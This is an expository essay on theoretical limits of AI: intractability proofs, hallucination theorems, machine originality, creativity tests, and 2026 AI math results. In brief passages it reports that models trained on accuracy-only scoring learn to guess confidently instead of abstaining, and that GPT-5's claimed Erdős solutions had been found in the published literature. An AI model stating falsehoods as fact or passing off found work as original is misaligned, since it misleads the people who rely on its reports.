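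Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the success rate of choosing at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

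Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even with this seemingly very low bar, the problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem. When *n* is 100, a fixed power such as *n*³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on the hardness of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of random strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. Despite the wide gap between these cases, Hirahara (2022) had already proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning programs in this sense is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem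 in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If any of them beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise they would almost certainly not be. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and with it every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe this is impossible, even for programs that use random numbers and occasionally err. Nobody has proved this assumption, which is written NP ⊄ BPP.

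Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which resembles people in undemanding tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also conclude that companies are wrong to call AGI inevitable.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D describes human behaviour. In their proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, which they say have no special connection to human cognition. They prove that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple rules are unlearnable in this sense, but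 it doesn't follow that human behaviour is unlearnable too.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting images by whether they are darker or brighter than a medium grey, which is trivial.

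Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can succeed if it suits the structure of its data, as the networks that learned ImageNet suited natural images. The distributions on which learning is known to fail look quite different, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it.

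Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. They had already stressed that D isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate samples from it. Guerzhoy thinks this restriction is far too weak, since it still allows hash functions and gibberish that no person would produce.

A more promising defence is that people with pen and paper can follow almost any algorithm, including a hash function, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that the problem may become much easier if the data include people's written working or the code for the algorithm. If the data leave these out, the task becomes as unnatural as predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. No person could do that either, so failing at it wouldn't put a machine below human level.

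Van Rooij and colleagues also call their result a lower bound, arguing that a real engineer has worse data than Ingenia and therefore a harder job. But they make Ingenia's job harder in another way by requiring her method to work on every distribution.

Language models also count against the conclusion that AI can't capture human behaviour even approximately. Predicting the next token means predicting a behaviour (what the writer put next) from a situation (the text so far). By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model like Chinchilla has a loss of about 2, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 13%. A random choice from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Present methods therefore do far better than chance on written language, though this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as *n* grows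 without limit.

Even a sound version of the proof would only be about imitating people. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly worry that psychologists will mistake AI systems for models of the mind. But a system can be a poor model of the mind and still be very capable, as chess programs are.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems, with a proof that a computer checked step by step. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2^(cn) for some constant *c* above zero. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than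 that.

The refutation does not affect the Ingenia Theorem, because the theorem's assumption, NP ⊄ BPP, is weaker than the one refuted. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps runs in less than exponential time, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result doesn't establish that P equals NP. If P equaled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, and the theorem's premise would be false.

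The refutation does weaken the inference from "intractable" to "astronomical". NP ⊄ BPP rules out running times that are fixed powers of *n*, but not a time like n^(log₂ n), which grows faster than any fixed power. When *n* is 100, that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which an ordinary computer can carry out within hours. Inferring exponential running times from NP-hardness requires a stronger assumption, and the standard one was the hypothesis that the model refuted.

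The new algorithm changes little for anyone with an actual 3-SAT problem to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. An algorithm can therefore overturn a central hypothesis about how running time grows and still make no difference at any input size people will ever encounter. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is also about growth. It doesn't give a running time for situations of any particular complexity, so it can't by itself support a conclusion about the next few decades.

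### Proofs that language models must make errors

A language model "hallucinates" when it states something false as if it were fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no model can be entirely free of hallucination. They represent the correct answers to all possible questions as a function *f* that a computer could calculate, and count any answer that differs from *f*'s as a hallucination.

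The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique also used to prove Gödel's theorem. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions. It then defines *f* so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, its answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. A computer can calculate *f* by running the models and changing their answers.

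The proof supports a practical conclusion only if people will want answers to functions like *f*. Xu and colleagues reason that a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes face a function it hasn't learned. That is true, but *f* was designed to disagree with the models, and nothing in the proof links it to medicine, law or any other subject. The argument also applies to every other computable procedure. If the human brain is computable, it applies to people, and they also make things up.

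*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models can't eliminate their own errors, so they need outside help such as a database to consult or a person to check their work. This is sensible advice, but the theorem is a weak reason for it. A model together with a fixed database is still a computable system, so there is some other function that it will get wrong. The database helps because it contains the answers people want.

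#### How often models must err

The diagonal argument doesn't show how often errors occur. A stronger version shows that a model errs on infinitely many questions, but those questions could all be more than a billion words long, so the errors would never matter in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the *probability* of an error can be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because people rarely ask very long questions. For any target error rate, such as one in a million, there is a length that no more than that fraction of the questions people ask will exceed. Only finitely many possible questions fall within that length, so a system could in principle learn the answer to every one.

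This reassurance is also rather theoretical, since the number of questions, though finite, may be far too large for any real training set to cover. The result depends on future questions resembling past ones. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that errors are unavoidable when a model faces an open-ended world. People face the same world, so this too gives no reason to expect machines to err more often than people do.

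*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative result, because it predicts where errors will occur. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. It doesn't apply to arithmetic or spelling, which have rules that a model can learn.

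Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive post-training largely because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores best. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by guessing (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain.

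They also deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a table, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers this program too, but only because its definition of hallucination includes answering "I don't know" wherever *f* gives a different answer. For a doctor or a lawyer, the difference between a false answer and no answer matters a great deal. Still, a system that always abstains is useless, even though it makes no false statements.

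#### Checking the answers

A system that can check its answers is less affected by this limit. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem correctly in only 1% of its attempts, but a program checks each proof and rejects every faulty one. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one proof has passed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the system never presents a faulty proof. In mathematics, programs can do this checking when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean.

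Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean statement was correct. The bound in the Lean statement is weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem, but low enough to refute the hypothesis. For many other kinds of work, no checker like Lean exists, and the error theorems don't establish how reliable a model can become in that work.

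### Perfect play and good play

Chess shows that a limit on perfect performance can be far above human level. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming anything about P and NP, that working out perfect play in a generalised version on *n* × *n* boards takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. No known program plays perfectly even on the ordinary board. But programs beat every human player, because people don't play perfectly either and the board has only 64 squares.

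The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bound on what AI or people can do, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. That goes a little too far, since modern encryption depends on problems that are hard at practical sizes. But many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice, such as finding the shortest route through a set of points. In 2006, researchers found the exact answer for one set of 85,900 points. An approximate answer can also be good enough, as a route 1% longer than the shortest would be for a delivery company.

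To prove that machines must stay below human level, one would have to define that level precisely and show that people reach it and that no feasible machine can. Lucas tried to show that people have an advantage, but he had to assume that people know they are consistent. The theorems about learning and hallucination don't compare machines with people.

Guerzhoy's taxonomy raises a further difficulty for anyone who thinks people are purely physical. Natural processes on Earth produced humans. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible time, either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or problems like this are easier than nearly everyone believes. This is a good reply to someone who claims that building such a system is intractable by *any* means, but a weaker one to someone who doubts only that machines can learn to think from recorded human behaviour,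 because evolution took billions of years and didn't use recordings.

Guerzhoy does agree with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. So the researchers in the UCL survey who called it inevitable were relying on trends and judgement, as were those who disagreed.

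## What it would take for a machine to be original

There is an older suspicion, not based on a theorem, that machines are limited to giving back what people have put into them. A deflationist can grant that language models pass exams and write working programs, and still deny that any of this work is original. How much this matters depends on whether "original" is defined as a property of the thing produced or of the mind that produced it.

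### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the suspicion that machines cannot originate anything in 1843, when she translated an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage had designed the engine as a general-purpose mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. In the long *Notes by the Translator* that she added to the article, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

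She wasn't belittling the engine. Just before this remark, she had warned that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, undervalue it. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. On her account, people have to supply the series of operations that leads to an answer, but she stressed that they don't have to know the answer in advance or be able to work it out by hand.

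Lovelace's remark fits Babbage's engine well but a language model badly. Developers write the training procedure, but nobody wrote the steps a trained model follows to find a proof. If ordering a model to learn counts as ordering it to do whatever it then learns, "whatever we know how to order it to perform" includes anything a machine could ever learn, and the remark no longer sets a limit on what machines can do.

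Turing (1950) read Lovelace as saying that the evidence she had gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality. He then answered two stronger versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching, or from following well-known general principles. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, and he attributed the contrary belief to the false assumption that a person who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Chess players, for example, have spent centuries discovering the consequences of rules that fit on a page.

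The first reply is better than the second, because surprise depends partly on the ignorance of the person surprised. Turing admitted that his own surprises came largely from hurried calculation. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Being unpredictable did not make those replies original, since dice rolls are unpredictable too.

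Turing asked a more searching question, whether a machine could develop a whole theory from a single idea, as a few human minds do. Most ideas that enter a mind die away, which he compared to neutrons in a small pile of uranium. He suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments that make behaviour more or less likely to recur. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle. He thought a pupil taught only this way would receive very little information. Present models get most of their information from text.

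### Novelty and value

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty plus value. In an essay for the Technical University of Munich, Barbini traces this pairing to papers by Stein in 1953 and Barron in 1955, and adds that originality predicts people's judgements of creativity better than usefulness does. Both are necessary, since a random string of letters is new but worthless and a multiplication table is useful but not new. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third requirement in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004). Patent law similarly requires that an invention not be obvious to someone skilled in the field.

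Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who works out unaided that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had an idea of the first kind, since others had it long before. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have absorbed so much that whatever is new to them is increasingly likely to be new to everyone. But the amount they have absorbed also makes novelty harder to establish. A teacher can usually find out whether a pupil looked up the answer, whereas few people can search everything a model was trained on.

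Boden's other distinction separates three ways of having a new idea:

- *Combining* familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
- *Exploring* a space of possibilities that already has rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue in an established style.
- *Transforming* the space itself, so that people can think what they couldn't think before. In the nineteenth century, geometers dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found consistent geometries that would earlier have seemed absurd.

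Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity, in some cases with impressive results. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, accept the first two for present systems but not the third. They argue that an agent chooses each step by predicting a likely continuation of human text, so it stays within the ideas people already have, even when it writes new tools for itself.

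This argument moves too quickly from "likely" to "already thought". A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of tokens, including the sentences, made mostly of ordinary words, that would introduce a new geometry. Training determines how probable those sentences are, and Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that further training could push a model away from human patterns. They also suspect that nobody may ever devise a good general test of transformational creativity. Without one, it is hard to check their denial or any company's claim to have achieved such creativity.

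### Whether originality requires a mind

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creativity requires an intention. In his example, someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person hasn't been creative. For the same reason, Gaut denies that a tree is creative, however elegant its canopy, because it has no beliefs or desires. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this requirement the "intentional agency condition". In its usual form, it requires creators to act on goals that they consciously represent and want to achieve.

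Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, also argue that nothing is creative unless the right kind of process produced it. They argue this partly because calling people creative is praise, and we don't praise people for things they aren't responsible for. They also appeal to how the word is used, since they think it is nonsense to call a sunset creative. They apply the point to AI in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, defending people's reluctance to call AI creative even when its pictures are beautiful.

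Mark Runco, a psychologist who co-wrote a standard reference on the definition of creativity as novelty plus value, calls what machines do "pseudo-creativity". Other writers say creativity requires imagination, emotion or understanding. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, grants that AI may have a claim to novelty and value, but holds that it lacks agency and also lacks curiosity, meaning a motivation to find things out.

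Helliwell (2024), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, sets out the argument from agency against AI creativity, which holds that creativity requires agency, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, intentional action requires mental states, and machines don't have mental states. Helliwell thinks this argument is less clear than it looks. Some philosophers hold that a system can have goals in the relevant sense without being conscious. Others point out that artists often don't know what they are making until they have made it, so a strict requirement of intention would exclude much human art.

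The psychologist Teresa Amabile drops the condition. She counts a product as creative if judges find it novel and appropriate, wherever it came from. But this leaves no way to explain why the visitor who spilled the paint wasn't creative. Peter Langland-Hassan looks for a middle position based on "tuning". If someone tunes a guitar to an open chord and strums it, the notes harmonise. That is no accident, even though the guitar has no intentions. Training tunes a neural network in much the same way that experience tunes a songwriter.

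Pearson and colleagues develop this into an account of creativity as an ability. In their view, a system is creative if its internal organisation lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. The visitor isn't creative because the next spill would almost certainly be a mess. Intentions are evidence of this ability, as are repeated success, adapting to obstacles and being able to explain the work afterwards, but none of these is essential. Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but we know it wasn't a fluke because she planned it carefully and writing it took many smaller feats of invention.

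This explains the paint example at least as well as the intention condition does, and it assumes less. Pearson and colleagues want a definition that fits how people talk, and they cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news up to 2022. But they concede that some of those uses may come from people denying that AI is creative. The account may also count too many things as creative. A kaleidoscope produces new and pretty patterns whenever someone turns it, and its maker designed it to. Pearson and colleagues could exclude it because the glass tumbles at random, but they only sketch how much control a system needs.

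Another way to deny AI the credit is to give it to the programmers or to the person who typed the request. Pearson and colleagues answer that none of these people could foresee what the system would produce. A patron doesn't become the painter by commissioning a portrait and choosing the sitter. The case is less clear when someone rewrites a request fifty times and keeps only one of the results.

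### Speech without a controlling stimulus

Noam Chomsky's view of ordinary conversation gives another reason to deny that machines are creative. Carchidi develops it in *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, which distinguishes creativity from "productivity", the power to combine elements by rules into new structures such as sentences. Creativity in Chomsky's sense means using that power as people do in conversation, where what they say has no limit in range and suits the situation, but nothing in the situation controls it.

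Chomsky made the point in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to explain speech as a response to stimuli. A person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", and Skinner would attribute this to something about the painting. But the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, or said nothing. Chomsky objected that we can identify the stimulus only once we have heard the response, so the stimulus doesn't explain anything.

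The idea goes back to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words when something acted on it, but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said in its presence. Language models can now do this, so Carchidi's argument relies on freedom from stimuli. A model produces nothing until it receives an input, and then it always produces something. Agents can work for much longer, but they still start from goals people gave them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents discussed unions and founded a religion, but people had registered and directed them, and the software prompted them at intervals to take part. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because random remarks don't suit the situation. By this standard, even a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős counts only as productivity.

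The comparison with people is uneven. We can easily show that a prompt causes a model to produce *some* output, but Chomsky challenged Skinner to say which response a stimulus would produce. We can't predict a model's story from a request for "a story" any better than we can predict a person's remark from the painting they are looking at. A model's output does follow mechanically from its weights, the whole input and any random numbers. But nobody has shown that a brain is different, and Carchidi allows that science might one day explain ordinary speech.

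Present models still mostly work on what others give them, while people take up and drop subjects of their own accord. This difference affects who sets the goals, but not how well a model can pursue them. Carchidi accepts this and doesn't think the difference prevents large effects on society and the economy. A capacity that depends on its inputs can be useful because it behaves mechanically.

### Cropley's ceiling

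David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims that the products of language models can't exceed 0.25 on a creativity scale from 0 to 1. He calculated this limit in a 2025 article in the Journal of Creative Behaviour and places it at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work. When the University of South Australia (2025) announced the result, he said that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM "never will."

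Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the reasoning with the sentence "The cat sat on the…". The word "mat" is an effective ending because it fits, but for the same reason everyone expects it. "Red wrench" is novel but makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats effectiveness and novelty as opposites and multiplies them. If effectiveness is a word's probability, *p*, and novelty is 1 − p, then creativity is

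C = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

The squared term is never negative, so C is at most ¼, which it reaches when p is ½. A word with a probability of 0.9 and a word with a probability of 0.1 both score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to people as well as machines. Any writer's next word has some probability given the words before it, so Shakespeare couldn't score more than 0.25 either. To score 1, a word would have to be both certain and impossible. The comparison with professionals works only if one measures models by this formula and people by some other standard.

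The formula also assumes that the most likely word is the most effective one, but the most likely way to finish a sentence may be a popular misconception. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) multiplies novelty by quality too, but it scores quality separately, by how well the output does the task. A response could then score 0.9 on both, for a product of 0.81.

Cropley is right that novelty and usefulness tend to conflict. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), ratings of originality and usefulness correlated at −0.49 on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. But Cropley's formula requires a correlation of −1, where every gain in novelty reduces effectiveness by the same amount. At −0.49, one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so many answers could still do well on both.

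#### From words to whole works

Suppose a model writes a story of 1,000 tokens, each of which had a probability of 0.5. Every token then gets the top score of 0.25. The probability of the whole story is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the model would almost certainly never write it again, even though no single word was surprising. The formula gives the whole story a score of practically zero, as it does every other long text, whether a masterpiece or gibberish. A limit on the scores of individual words therefore doesn't establish a limit for whole stories.

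Originality in a plot or a proof seldom depends on rare wording. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 expert writers made 7,542 judgements of expressions in human and AI-generated text. They were somewhat more likely to find rarer sequences of words creative, but even among the rarest quarter of expressions, they considered only about 9% creative. Making a model choose less probable words is also a poor way to get new ideas out of it. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found that raising a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, correlated only weakly with the novelty of its stories.

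#### Training and search

After pre-training, a probable word is roughly one that a human writer would have been likely to use, but reinforcement learning can make original solutions probable too. If a model had learned to give each token of a new proof a probability of 99%, Cropley's formula would score each token at 0.0099, as if the proof were a cliché, even though it would be predictable only to the model.

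Developers can also reward novelty directly. Albalak and colleagues trained one model to write a short hint for each request. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, read the hint before responding. The first model was rewarded when the responses were good, differed from one another and differed from a reference set of responses to the same request. On average, 22.8 of every 64 responses were novel, good and distinct, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the responding model itself. With the hints, four leading models that had played no part in the training gave between 4.5 and 10 times as many distinct responses, at slightly higher quality.

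The study shows that a model can move away from its most likely responses without the loss of quality that Cropley's formula predicts. It doesn't show that models have reached a professional standard, since "novel" here means unlike the reference responses, and software scored the quality. Albalak and colleagues also identify a more serious difficulty than Cropley's. Rewarding a model for a creative answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, which is then no longer new. They avoid this by rewarding the hints instead of the answers.

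Search weakens the link between probability and quality further, because a system can make many attempts and keep a rare good one. That works for formal proofs, which a program can check, but no program can reliably pick out a good novel. Dolan notes that Cropley's analysis assumes simple ways of choosing each word and leaves out elaborate prompting and human editing. Cropley's warning about formulaic work is most convincing under those conditions, when people publish a model's first attempt unedited.

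### Inner states and outward results

The intention condition, even if correct, doesn't limit what language models can make, as Cropley's ceiling would if it were real. Someone who accepts Gaut's definition can consistently expect machines to discover drugs and prove important theorems without being creative. Boden thought that whether computers could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no clear answer. The answer may affect whom we praise and how we value a painting, but not how well a drug works.

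Evolution produces novelty without intention. Bacteria evolve new defences against antibiotics, and doctors have to deal with them whether or not evolution counts as creative. The same goes for a new kind of cyberattack that a program devises. The intention condition is a claim about what the word "creative" means, so it gives deflationists no grounds for predicting that machines won't do such things.

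Lacking an inner state would limit a machine's results only if some results required that state. Curiosity is perhaps the most plausible example. A system with no motive to find things out might be bad at choosing questions, and the models that Hall and Myers tested in political science did mostly fail to pick better questions than a leading scholar had. But the claim that good research requires curiosity is a causal one, and people can test it by examining the questions that models choose. If models learn to choose well, either they have acquired something like curiosity or the work doesn't require it.

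## Tests of machine originality

People can judge what machines produce without settling whether a machine could "really" be creative. Researchers have tried psychological tests, blind reviews of research ideas and, in 2026, famous open problems in mathematics. The strength of the evidence varies widely, because a reviewer can mistake an already published idea for a new one.

### Divergent thinking

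Psychologists often measure creativity with short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In one well-known test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs.

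In another test, participants list ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program scores the list by how rarely the words turn up in similar contexts. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, compared several models with about 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model.

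These scores are weak evidence of originality. The unusual-uses test is decades old, so a model has probably read many earlier answers to it. Knowing which words occur together helps on the noun test, and models learn something close to this in pre-training. Neither test measures whether an idea would work. Psychologists use them on people because scores are somewhat related to later creative achievement, but nobody has established a similar relationship for machines.

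### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested something closer to real creative work in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 researchers in language technology to write a proposal each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't tell them apart by the prose. The 79 expert reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 10, and the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, though that difference could have been due to chance.

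The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of their idea during the study and considered it average by their own standards. The reviewers also found the proposals hard to judge, and agreed with one another only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team tested whether the ideas were good. They assigned the proposals at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

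Some AI-generated ideas may have seemed novel only because reviewers didn't know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from earlier work. A reviewer who isn't looking for the source can easily mistake such a proposal for a new idea.

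All of these models are old by now. In newer tests, such as TasteVal and Hall and Myers's study in political science, models did better at designing research than at finding new ideas or questions.

### More ideas, less variety

An idea can also be good and still add little, because many other people have had it too. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get one idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than unaided stories.

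Later work found stronger versions of the same effect. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) examined ideas for a toy made from a fan and a brick. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Changing models doesn't help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

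Post-training may cause part of this sameness. Padmakumar and He (2023) found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they wrote with one that had only been pre-trained. Albalak and colleagues' success with hints also suggests that developers can change this.

Sameness is a serious fault in fiction or advertising. It matters less in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough and a thousand similar failures waste only computing time.

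### Mathematics from May to October 2026

A famous open problem is a very clean test of originality. If experts have looked for an answer for decades, the model can't have copied it from a textbook, and a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. The test works only if the problem really is open. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several of Paul Erdős's conjectures. As Marcus recounts, the model had found them in the published literature, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

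Seven months later, in May 2026, AI did disprove an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, according to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. AI was answering a question that a person had asked.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Problems in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated answer that such a flow can blow up, with a written proof and a formal one in Lean.

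People had already done much of the preparatory work. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that solutions to several related equations can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained that they had extended a method developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow, and each time the slower motion amplifies the ripples until they dominate. Alpöge and Buckmaster's arguments contained "significant AI input", which they had spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form before outside events forced them to publish early.

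*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem is unaffected, but the Lean check doesn't establish that the written argument is correct.

#### The October releases

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. On either figure, people did little more for most of them than choose the problem and type it in.

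OpenAI released its model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Lance Fortnow recorded in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that human researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

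### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, although a research version of Claude had just made an advance on a related question about prime numbers. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up these proportions predicts 50,849,235 primes below a billion. The actual count is 50,847,534, which is 1,701 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *n* never grows much faster than √n, which for a billion is about 31,600. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the error. He conjectured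 that all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½.

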